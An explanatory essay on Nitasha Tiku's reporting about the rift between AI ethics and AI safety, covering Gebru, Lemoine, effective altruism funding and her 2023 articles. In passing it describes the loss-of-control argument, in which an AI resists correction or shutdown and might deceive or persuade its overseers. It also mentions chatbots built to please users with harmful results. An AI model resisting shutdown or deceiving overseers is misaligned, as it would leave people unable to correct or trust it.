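# Nitasha Tiku's reporting on the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

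## Nitasha Tiku and the dispute before 2023

Nitasha Tiku is a journalist who has covered technology culture for The Washington Post and has written often about the people who build artificial intelligence and the people who criticise it. In 2023 she published two articles on a dispute between two camps of those critics. The AI ethics camp works on harms that AI causes now, such as bias, surveillance, exploited labour and unaccountable companies. The AI safety camp works to stop advanced AI from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. Both want limits on what AI companies do, but by the spring of 2023 they were frequently opponents. The dispute began before Tiku's two articles, and she had been reporting on its people and institutions since 2020.

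Tiku studied English and comparative literature at Columbia University and earned a master's in journalism at New York University. According to Roush (2026), in *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*, Tiku worked at Inc., The New York Observer, NYmag.com, Valleywag, The Verge, BuzzFeed News and Wired before joining the Post in 2019. For Wired, Tiku wrote a cover story on turmoil inside Google, based on interviews with dozens of current and former employees. Tiku also wrote about the undemocratic side of tech philanthropy and a church that tried to market religion to software engineers. This beat was more about belief, money and status than computer science, which probably helps explain why Tiku began covering AI through its people and funders.

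The Post laid Tiku off on 4 February 2026, when it cut roughly 350 staff. Some weeks later its editors began asking a few of them to return. The Post had not announced any names, but Columbia Journalism Review's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026) listed Tiku among them in April, judging by the paper's coverage. The returning reporters worked under what their union called a "delayed layoff", which ran through July, and a Post spokesperson said the paper had made no promises about jobs afterwards. The Post is Tiku's last confirmed employer, though the job may not have lasted past the summer.

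### The two camps

AI ethics draws on computer science, law, sociology and the study of civil rights. Its researchers typically measure failures in products already on sale. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' gender-classification software on photographs of African and European members of parliament. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Standard test sets held mostly lighter-skinned faces, so an ordinary accuracy score hid the gap. Regulators or companies could respond to such findings at once with audits, better records of where data came from, and sometimes a decision not to sell the product.

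Tiku has also reported on such harms. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin described how xAI embraced sexualised material and ignored internal warnings. Staff on its human data team had received a waiver asking them to pledge to work with such content.

AI safety has different origins. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed this idea into a worry about controlling such machines, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership. The phrase "AI safety" also had a more modest meaning that included practical problems such as car crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues,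 used a cleaning robot as its running example. One problem was how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. People in the safety camp see this as a small case of a larger problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The part of AI safety that works on this problem is called AI alignment.

The argument for expecting a loss of control begins with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks. Nobody knows how to write down, or train into a system, exactly the goals that people want. Whatever goal a system ends up with, it will usually achieve more of it if it has extra resources and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist correction. A system that plans better than its overseers might succeed.

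Many researchers in AI ethics doubted most of these steps. They did not think that text-predicting programs were on the way to such abilities, or that it made sense to say a program has goals. They thought companies were the ones to watch, because companies decide what to build, whose data to take and whom to expose to the results. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is. If the chance is substantial, work on today's biased software looks urgent but secondary, but if it is close to nil, talk of runaway machines seems to help companies avoid discussing their present conduct.

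### Effective altruism, longtermism and Open Philanthropy

The two sides also disagree about values, and much of that disagreement concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. EA took shape around 2009 to 2011, largely at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to charities backed by good evidence. Early supporters favoured charities that provided mosquito nets and deworming pills. Part of the movement later turned to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

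A 2013 calculation by Bostrom shows how a movement devoted to mosquito nets could come to focus on AI. If the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, and a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8), the expected gain is at least 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives. On these assumptions, even a tiny reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) outweighs nearly anything a donor could do for people alive today. Critics reply that the calculation multiplies one guess by another, and that the method could justify almost any neglect of the living.

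Many people in AI safety do not rely on such tiny probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten. At those odds, a person can be alarmed without caring about the far future, because the danger would affect people now living and their children. The case for concern depends on longtermism only when the probability is very small. The argument over values therefore depends on the argument over likelihood, and a critic who refutes longtermism has not answered someone who accepts Ord's estimate.

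EA became a large source of money and recruits for AI safety. The largest EA-linked funder of AI safety in 2023 was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which mainly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2017 it had granted $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. EA and AI safety are still distinct, since many EA donors give only to global health and some safety researchers want nothing to do with EA.

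### Tiku's reports from 2020 to 2022

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she left the company in December 2020, in a dispute over a research paper on the dangers of large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it. Tiku's 23 December article in the Post was headlined *Google hired Timnit Gebru to be an outspoken critic of unethical AI*, and the headline went on to say that Google had then fired her for it, which is Gebru's account and which Google disputed.

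Google told employees that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper was below standard and its authors had not followed the approval process, as Wired later recounted. According to Dean, Gebru had set conditions for staying, and Google had declined them and accepted her departure. Gebru said Google had fired her, and she blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) reported in The New York Times that she believed the more immediate cause was an email she had sent to colleagues the day before, in which she despaired of Google's efforts to hire minorities.

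The two accounts overlap, since Gebru did set conditions and Google did choose to end her employment at once. The dispute is over motive, for which outsiders had mostly indirect evidence. In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru said that her manager, Samy Bengio, had probably been shielding her team until then, and that women made up 39% of his hires, compared with 14% for Google Research. According to Outlook India, more than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Wired found that sympathy for Gebru grew as the disputed paper circulated among AI researchers.

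Eighteen months later, on 11 June 2022, Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, had come to believe that LaMDA, the company's chatbot generator, was sentient. Lemoine had started talking to LaMDA the previous autumn to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech, and the conversations moved on to religion. He said that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have thought it was a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics". Tiku also cited a Google spokesperson, who said that the evidence pointed against sentience, and two critics of the company, the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Bender and Mitchell both warned that people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text. When Tiku tried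 LaMDA, it replied that it did not think of itself as a person, which Lemoine attributed to Tiku treating it like a robot. The exchange somewhat supports Bender and Mitchell, because if a program describes itself however the questioner seems to want, its descriptions are not evidence of what it is.

Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality. He had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA and spoken to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google had fired him by the end of July, Prater (2022) reported in Fortune. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that AI researchers agreed Lemoine was wrong, though the article also took the episode as a sign of big problems in the field.

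The two camps disagreed about what those problems were. The Washington Post's *The Google engineer who thinks its AI has come alive* (2022), a podcast episode that followed Tiku's story, presented the danger as AI that impersonates humans. That is an AI ethics reading, and Gebru and Mitchell made the same argument in an opinion article for the Post that June, noting that they had warned Google about exactly this confusion. The AI safety camp had less at stake in the affair than the headlines implied, because its argument concerns what a system can do and what it pursues, and a machine could escape human control without feeling anything.

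Tiku turned to the money behind AI safety in November 2022, after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, owing its customers billions of dollars. Bankman-Fried had been EA's most famous donor. He had gone into finance to give his earnings away, an idea MacAskill had suggested when Bankman-Fried was a student. His FTX Future Fund had promised at least $100 million for longtermist causes in 2022, with AI among its priorities. MacAskill worked with the fund until its whole team resigned on 10 November. Tiku's article, *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, appeared in the Post on 17 November. The charge in the title is that his association with a movement for doing good made people slower to ask where the money came from. That is a serious criticism of EA's judgement, but it has no bearing on whether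 anyone can control advanced AI.

### A split already in print

The press had described two camps before Tiku's 2023 articles. In August 2022 Kelsey Piper published *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* in Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, so the view it gave was nearer the safety side. The article compared AI ethics, which focuses on bias and privacy, with AI alignment, and reported each camp's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers thought that the alignment camp ignored real problems in favour of ones that might never arise. Piper also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who conceded that some people who work on long-term policy overlook the immediate harms of AI. Piper thought the quarrel unnecessary, and compared it with climate science, where people who study today's heatwaves do not usually denounce those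 who model the worst cases for the end of the century. The comparison is appealing but a little too easy, because climate scientists mostly agree that the later harm is coming, and the two AI camps had no such agreement.

The quarrel became much more public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, released an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace them. They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and proposed measures that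 had little to do with extinction, such as liability for harm that AI causes and watermarks for synthetic media.

On 31 March the news site Semafor published a map of AI's factions. The same day, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the pause letter. Its first footnote had cited their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper over which Gebru had left Google, does not make that claim. It discusses the cost of ever larger models, the prejudices they absorb from unexamined data, and the ease with which readers mistake fluent output for understanding. The title refers to the paper's description of a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

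In their reply, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had made similar proposals themselves. But they argued that fearmongering and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations, and they attributed that emphasis to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what they build. A six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 would have done neither, and it would have left every existing system on the market.

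## What the 2023 articles say and whom they quote

The April guide appeared less than two weeks after the exchange over the pause letter, and it opens with that letter. The republished copy of 12 April, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), has no byline, so it does not itself confirm that Tiku wrote the guide. Tiku's authorship of the July report is clearer, because Lizka (2023) named Tiku as the author in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day the report came out. The guide sorts people in AI into groups, while the July report follows a student organiser at Stanford and the two teachers of a class there on human extinction.

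### The four groups in the April guide

The guide has four groups: AI Safety, AGI Believers, AI Doomers and AI Ethicists. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as smart and capable as a human. Each entry covers the group's argument, who is behind it and how much influence it has.

The AI Safety entry starts with the phrase's older, practical meaning. It then describes a newer field that tries to make AI systems obey their programmers' intentions and to prevent a power-seeking system from harming people just to avoid being turned off. This is a brief but fair summary of the argument about loss of control. The entry connects the field to EA and, for "some adherents", to longtermism. Its example is Bostrom's idea that a safe superhuman AI could help humanity colonise the stars and create trillions of future people.

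According to the guide, AGI Believers also care about safety but are "extremely excited" about building AGI. Some hoped that GPT-4 had put them on the path to it. OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had cited AGI in their mission statements. AI Doomers share many beliefs and several online forums with the safety group, but have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life. Their leading voice is Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

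The last entry covers AI ethicists, who had warned for years about biased outputs, a flood of synthetic media and AI that sounds deceptively human. Many of them think that talk of an apocalypse overstates what AI can do and helps companies market it. They also argue that focusing on the technology can hide the decisions people made in building it, and let a company escape blame when its model gives bad medical advice or violates someone's privacy.

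This scheme has a clear advantage over a two-sided account because it separates people who warn about AGI from people eager to build it. The distinction between AI Safety and AI Doomers is weaker, since the two groups accept much the same argument and differ mainly over how likely a bad outcome is. The guide does describe its subgroups as "fairly fluid". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists many more groups, including regulators, security professionals and the open-source community.

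The fluidity is clearest in the funding. Open Philanthropy funded both AI safety research and MIRI. The investor Peter Thiel also funded MIRI, and Yudkowsky introduced him to DeepMind, a detail the guide takes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and made the largest donation to the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the pause letter. These connections support the ethicists' suspicion that the people who fear AGI and the people who build it share a social circle. They are weaker evidence about motives, since someone who believes AGI is coming could sincerely fund both a laboratory and its critics.

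The guide is less careful with Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide shutdown. In its summary, he called for American airstrikes on foreign data centres if necessary. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quoted his words about destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His Time essay proposed such a strike as a last resort for enforcing an international ban. That is still extreme, but enforcing a treaty by force is different from one country bombing others on its own authority.

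### How even the guide is

The guide aims to explain the "financial incentives" behind the factions as well as their ideologies, and it names donors for three of the four. It lists Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund under AI Safety, and Thiel and Musk under AGI Believers. According to the entry on doomers, which is the most specific, MIRI received $1.6 million from Thiel, about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy in five grants between 2016 and 2020, and later some money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

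Under "Who is behind it?", the guide's entry on the ethicists lists researchers. It includes Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute but not the foundations that had backed the institute since its launch in 2021, such as MacArthur and Ford. This omission may be defensible, since AI ethics had no single donor as dominant as Open Philanthropy, and the entry cites an article in which the researchers Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji pointed out that underfunded junior scholars often do the crucial work. But without figures, readers cannot judge the difference in scale. Listing donors also invites readers to think that people believe what they are paid to believe, and the guide does this for everyone except the ethicists.

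The guide also cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated the probability that human inability to control AI could end humanity. Their median answer was 10%. The guide adds that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received support from four EA-affiliated organisations. This is worth disclosing because funders can affect which questions a survey asks, but it does not show that the researchers who answered were wrong or had anything to do with EA.

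The guide does credit safety-minded people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with finding "some useful ways of making AI safer for users", but it gives no example. An obvious one is training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method that researchers worried about alignment helped develop.

Overall, though, the wording favours the ethicists. Tiku herself calls the paper on language models that Gebru co-wrote "farsighted", but she attributes the view that Yudkowsky's theories are "prescient" to some people inside his world. Unnamed experts explain that GPT-4 acquired its skills by ingesting massive amounts of data, and most of them deny that such tools have a humanlike understanding of text. How much these systems can do is one of the main questions that divide the camps, and Tiku presents something close to the ethicists' answer as background.

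Every quotation in the guide comes from a public statement. The guide quotes an essay and a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and President Biden's remark that AI "could be" dangerous. For the ethicists, it quotes Birhane and Raji's article in Wired and comments that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, made to the news site VentureBeat. A few words of the pause letter appear, but the guide quotes none of the people it describes under AI Safety or AI Doomers. The quotation under AI Doomers is from Altman, who suggested in a tweet that Yudkowsky, whose main aim is to stop AGI, might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for accelerating it.

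The short explainer is built from published remarks, which is normal practice, but as a result the people quoted don't respond to one another. Venkatasubramanian accused unnamed people of an "organized campaign of fearmongering" that detracted from work on real problems, and this distraction claim gets no reply. It also appears under the question of how much influence the ethicists have, which it does little to answer. The better evidence on that question is mixed, since Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter had been laying off their AI ethics teams, while Gebru had spoken before the European Parliament.

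### Who speaks in the July report

The July report, which the Anchorage Daily News republished in full, is about the growth of AI safety groups at elite universities. Unlike the guide, it includes interviews. Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, the main funder, commented under Lizka's post that Tiku had let the organisation respond to several points before publication.

The table lists the eight people whose views matter most to the report and roughly how many words Tiku quotes directly from each.

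| Speaker | Role in July 2023 | Camp | Quoted or paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Mukobi | Stanford graduate, organiser of a campus AI safety group | AI safety | Both; about 75 words |
| Paul Edwards | Stanford fellow, co-teacher of a class on human extinction | Neither; sceptical of rogue AI | Both; about 50 words |
| Mike Levine | Spokesperson for Open Philanthropy | AI safety (funder) | Both; 16 words |
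| Timnit Gebru | Former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team | AI ethics | Both; 5 words |
| Steve Luby | Stanford professor of medicine, Edwards's co-teacher | Neither; sympathetic to AI safety | Both; 4 words |
| Shazeda Ahmed | Postdoctoral researcher at Princeton | None given; studies the AI safety community | Paraphrased |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capitalist | Neither; wants AI to advance quickly | Paraphrased |
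| Holden Karnofsky | Co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy | AI safety (funder) | Paraphrased, from a blog post |

Mukobi and Edwards account for more than four-fifths of the quoted words, and each appears in about a dozen of the roughly 45 paragraphs. About three-quarters of Mukobi's quoted words come from a blog post and emails to students. Tiku writes that he was more measured in conversation than in his emails, so the quotes mostly make him sound less measured than he did in person.

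The case for taking rogue AI seriously therefore comes largely from Mukobi, a 23-year-old who had just graduated, and a funder's spokesperson. Much more senior people shared Mukobi's concern, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Near the end, Tiku mentions that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, but she quotes neither. This matters most when Edwards argues that AI could not take over the computers it would need to end humanity, because too many humans are in the loop and will be for 20 or 30 years. An experienced alignment researcher might have replied that a capable system could deceive those humans or persuade them to help, but nobody in the article challenges Edwards's forecast.

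The ethics camp gets even less space. Gebru's whole quotation is "The conversation is just hijacked." Tiku then summarises the complaint of Gebru and other ethicists that the AI safety movement draws attention away from existing harms and drowns out calls for remedies. The examples are racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and models trained on artists' work without payment. Ethicists do not appear again. Bristow and colleagues cited the July report for the word "hijack" in their list of the ethics camp's objections to the alignment camp.

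Levine's answer comes directly after the complaint. He agreed that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. But he said they have the same root as the more theoretical dangers, which is that AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He added that Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the theoretical risks because others were neglecting them, and compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

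This is a reasonable account of some biased software, where a developer wants fair decisions and gets unfair ones, but it does not fit the artists' complaint. When a company trains a model on pictures without paying for them, the system works as intended, and the artists object to the company's choice. The April guide included the ethicists' point about human decisions, which would have been a good reply to Levine, but the July report leaves it out.

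Edwards and Luby do not fit either camp. Edwards calls himself "an apocalypse guy", and their class covers pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear winter as well as AI. He does not object to studying human extinction and doubts only that AI will cause it. The two men also direct the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, helped to launch with grants. Edwards, the report's main sceptic, therefore had little to gain from his doubts, which makes him more credible as a critic.

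Ahmed studies how ideologies about AI permeate institutions, according to UCLA DataX, a data research programme where Ahmed later worked. The July report paraphrases Ahmed as saying that the AI safety movement has influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed wrote with colleagues, examines how those structures work, including career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

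Much of Tiku's report takes the same approach, describing reading groups, free books, fellowships and workshops. (Open Philanthropy later disputed the impression its grant figures gave.) Such details can explain why a belief spreads among students, but they cannot settle whether it is true. Tiku does include one reason to think it might be true, which is that by 2022 AI was advancing so fast that the warnings Mukobi had heard began to seem prescient.

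### Wording and order in the July report

Tiku's own phrases are often harsher than those of the people quoted. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found some of them preoccupied with "a purely hypothetical risk", in which a machine as clever as a person wipes out humanity. That phrase may well reflect what Edwards thinks, but it appears in the article without quotation marks, so the wording is Tiku's. Tiku also describes Silicon Valley as "enthralled" by a scenario from the fringes of tech culture, and the safety forums as places where people accept "dorm-room musings" at face value, but calls the ethicists' examples "existing harms". Dividing the field into existing and hypothetical dangers is accurate within limits, but it is also how the ethics camp prefers to divide it. Jeff Kaufman, who commented under Lizka's post, found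 the tone somewhat unsupportive.

The July article also describes the danger in less detail than the April guide did. In the July version, an AI becomes fixated on a goal, perhaps a mundane one such as making paper clips, and causes human extinction pursuing it. The article leaves out the step in which the AI gathers resources and resists correction, so readers do not learn why a fixation on paper clips would kill anyone. The April guide had at least mentioned a machine that resists being turned off.

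The definition of AI alignment also changes, from making systems obey their programmers' intentions in April to "embedding human ethics into AI systems" in July. A weapon that reliably kills whomever its owner selects would count as aligned only under the April definition. Many of the harms that worry ethicists arise when a system does what a powerful owner wants, so the definition affects whether alignment would help with them.

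The two articles also classify the AI companies differently. The April guide put OpenAI and DeepMind among the AGI Believers, with safety researchers as one influence inside them. The July report describes these companies and Anthropic as "mission-driven" and racing to build a good kind of AI to prevent the catastrophe, which is how the companies liked to describe themselves. This description places the safety movement closer to the industry than the guide did, and makes it harder to see that some people in AI safety wanted the same companies to stop.

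In the longest critical passage, midway through the article, Tiku recounts the fall of Bankman-Fried and an old racist message by Bostrom, after which Mukobi's group stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence*. The next paragraph reports that Mukobi did not mention EA or longtermism in an email advertising a seminar on AI safety. This placement makes the omission look like concealment. An email about an AI seminar doesn't particularly need to mention EA, but the suspicion gets some support from Mukobi's own plan for the group, in which he wrote of "reputational hazards" and of avoiding outreach to "unaligned AI professors".

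After that the tone softens. Tiku writes that Luby seems to find the arguments persuasive, and he says that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still considers climate change a bigger threat, but the release of ChatGPT and other models has convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. The article ends with a planned course on alignment in Stanford's computer science department. Edwards says it "will be a regular Stanford class", taught by a postdoctoral fellow instead of students or outside experts.

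The July report thus ends with acceptance of the subject and wariness of the movement that promoted it. Edwards had complained earlier that the forums formed an "alternate universe" without the academic world. An ordinary university course would answer that complaint but not Gebru's, because a respectable course on alignment could draw attention away from mortgage algorithms as easily as a student club could. The report is mainly about the conflict between a well-funded student movement and academic standards of evidence, and the quarrel between ethics and safety is a smaller part of it than the April guide might lead a reader to expect.

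### Tiku's reports from 2024 on

In March 2024 Tiku covered a demand that people in both camps could support. Outside researchers test AI models by trying to make them misbehave, but the companies' terms of service often forbid this. An open letter asked the companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. AVID, which helped write the letter, thanked Tiku in *Safe harbor letter* for covering it in the Post.

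The split matters little in this kind of testing because both sides do much the same work. Researchers checking a model for racial stereotypes and those checking whether it will help with a weapon both write prompts that companies don't want written, and both risk losing their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* lists misuse, bias and copyright together among the flaws such testing investigates. Bristow and colleagues count the letter among their examples of collaboration across the divide.

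A July 2024 report on OpenAI by Pranshu Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Tiku crosses the divide between AI ethics and AI safety in another way. Its opening, which the blog Learning Ecosystems reproduced, concerns whistleblowers who had complained to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for staff who raised concerns with federal regulators. Stephen Kohn filed their letter, according to his law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, in *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say*.

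The danger was "grave risks" to humanity, which is the language of AI safety. Ethicists had been asking for this sort of remedy, in which a public authority makes a company obey the law and protects its workers. A person could support the complaint without any view on whether AI will ever escape human control, since regulators cannot assess any risk that employees are afraid to describe.

By the end of 2024 Tiku was covering companion chatbots, a subject on which the split between AI ethics and AI safety more or less disappears. In *Some teens’ relationships with chatbots can spiral toward danger*, an article for the radio station KCRW, Chiriguayo and Ta drew on Tiku to explain how these products work. Parents in Texas had just sued the company Character.AI, after an earlier suit by a Florida mother who said its chatbot had driven her son to suicide. The characters are labeled as chatbots,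 but their makers design them to be agreeable and to reflect what a user says.

This is a present harm, and it recalls the ethicists' old warning about software that sounds human. It also resembles the problem alignment researchers describe, in which a system pursues a goal its makers chose, such as pleasing the user, with results they presumably did not want. The parents could bring their case without either theory. Tiku's later report with Siddiqui and Dwoskin, on sexualised material at xAI, likewise concerned what a company chose to build and which warnings it ignored.

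## How both camps and later writers responded

The safety side answered the July report quickly. Lizka's neutral summary on the Effective Altruism Forum drew five comments within two days. The comment with by far the most votes came from Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy, who accepted Tiku's figures but objected to the impression they left.

### Open Philanthropy's figures

Tiku had written that Open Philanthropy alone put "nearly half a billion dollars" into "a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". Her previous sentence describes rich philanthropists recruiting "an army of elite college students", so a reader could easily conclude that most of the money went to students. Gertler accepted the figure as the organisation's total spending on AI over eight years, if part of its wider spending on EA and existential risk counts as AI spending. But he said that less than 5% had gone to student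 groups, courses and similar activities. On a total of $500 million, that is less than about $25 million, or roughly $3 million a year at most.

Tiku's own figures support the same conclusion. A student leader could receive up to $80,000 a year plus $14,500 for health insurance, and a group could receive up to $100,000 a year for expenses. Tiku counted about 20 campuses where AI safety groups had recently appeared. If each had a leader receiving the maximum and spent its whole allowance, the cost would be 20 × $194,500, or about $3.9 million a year, which is less than 1% of half a billion dollars.

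Much of the rest went to institutions. Besides its $30 million for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave two grants totaling $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023). If Gertler's total includes these grants, they are about five times the maximum that could have gone to student activities.

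Few students received close to the maximum amounts either. Gertler said that $80,000 was the rate for someone who took a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city, and that most organisers received much less. He shared an American organiser's budget as typical for a group, with about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat. The total of $7,500 is 7.5% of the maximum Tiku reported.

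The article was more selective than wrong. "As much as" and "up to" were accurate, and Tiku's list of what the half-billion paid for begins with think tanks and includes research funding. The phrase about a pipeline of talent is the weakest part, because grants to think tanks and laboratories are not mainly for recruiting people. Tiku also didn't say what period the half-billion covered. Including the typical grant size alongside each maximum would have addressed most of Gertler's complaint.

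Gertler's figures need some caution too, because he worked for the organisation under scrutiny, did not list the grants behind the 5%, and left organisers' pay out of his sample budget. Stanford, the article's main example, was also unusually well funded, since Open Philanthropy had given Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million for their initiative there. Even $20 million or so is a lot to spend on getting students interested in one subject.

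### The climate analogy

Gertler also answered the distraction claim with a climate comparison similar to Piper's. He argued that concern about a large rise in sea level does not distract from today's storms, so concern about catastrophic AI need not distract from biased algorithms. He thought the two concerns could reinforce each other, since bias arises partly because developers struggle to make AI systems behave as intended. His claim of a partial cause is more careful than his colleague Levine's answer to Tiku, which cited a single root.

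The climate analogy depends on a shared remedy. Cutting emissions reduces both heatwaves and later sea-level rise, so a climate campaigner rarely has to choose between them. Some measures against AI harms work the same way, such as testing a model before its release, but a law that made companies pay artists for training data, for example, would do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control.

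Even if the two camps shared a remedy, politicians might have time for only one camp's concerns. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser whose complaint about fearmongering Tiku had quoted in April, made this argument to Bordelon in October. He said there was a feeling that Congress would act on AI once and then stop paying attention. If he was right, a law written around extinction could leave present harms unaddressed for years, even if every senator cared about them. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded, replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once. That is true, but it doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian's concern about how legislators would behave.

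### Objections to the wording

Two other commenters on the Forum disagreed about the article's tone. Nathan Young thought it was "within tolerance" and "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman placed it about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive, and gave reasons that readers can check against the article.

Kaufman's best point is his objection to Tiku calling rogue AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Tiku introduces pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear winter as "familiar threats to the species", but none of these has wiped out humanity, and nobody has ever seen a nuclear winter. Kaufman went too far, though, in saying that the AI dangers Edwards worried about were equally hypothetical. His example was autonomous weapons, but Edwards also listed surveillance and misinformation, which were already common.

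He was right to object to the description of posts on the safety forums as "dorm-room musings accepted at face value." A few lines earlier, Tiku reports that Edwards found the forums work like a form of peer review, in which authors change their text in response to comments, so the commenters are not accepting the work at face value.

Kaufman's objection to the word "theoretical" is weaker. Tiku applies it to rogue AI, but also uses it when reporting Levine's point that pandemics had seemed theoretical until the coronavirus arrived, which supports the safety camp. Kaufman also disliked the suggestion that philanthropists wanted students to put rogue AI ahead of other threats, calling it a "fixed-pie framing". This framing is fair for careers, because a graduate who goes into alignment research is not going into malaria research, and EA openly encourages people to rank causes.

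His complaint about Holden Karnofsky is partly right. Tiku cites a blog post by Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, to show that the foundation began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, and mentions in the same sentence that his wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic. The next sentence gives his view that there was little money or status in the subject at the time. The placement encourages doubt about his view, but Anthropic was only two years old when Bordelon wrote about it in October 2023, so it could not have influenced a decision made in 2016. The family tie was still worth disclosing, because in 2023 Karnofsky helped run the largest funder in a field where Anthropic was a leading company, but Tiku should have said when Anthropic was founded.

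Kaufman thought Bostrom's racist message was not really relevant. The message has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but the student group changed its book giveaway because of it. Tiku also reported that Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, saw the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's.

Young and Kaufman's views were not very far apart. Kaufman thought that Tiku had tried to present the facts accurately, and he noticed the friendlier ending, but overall he guessed that the article was mostly meant to promote controversy. The Post's subtitle is some evidence for this, since it described a "billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI". Lizka pointed out that journalists don't usually choose their headlines. Another commenter, Linch, answered that people who complain about a bad headline care about its quality, not who wrote it. Linch's answer is reasonable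 if the complaint is against the newspaper, but it would be unfair to blame Tiku for the subtitle.

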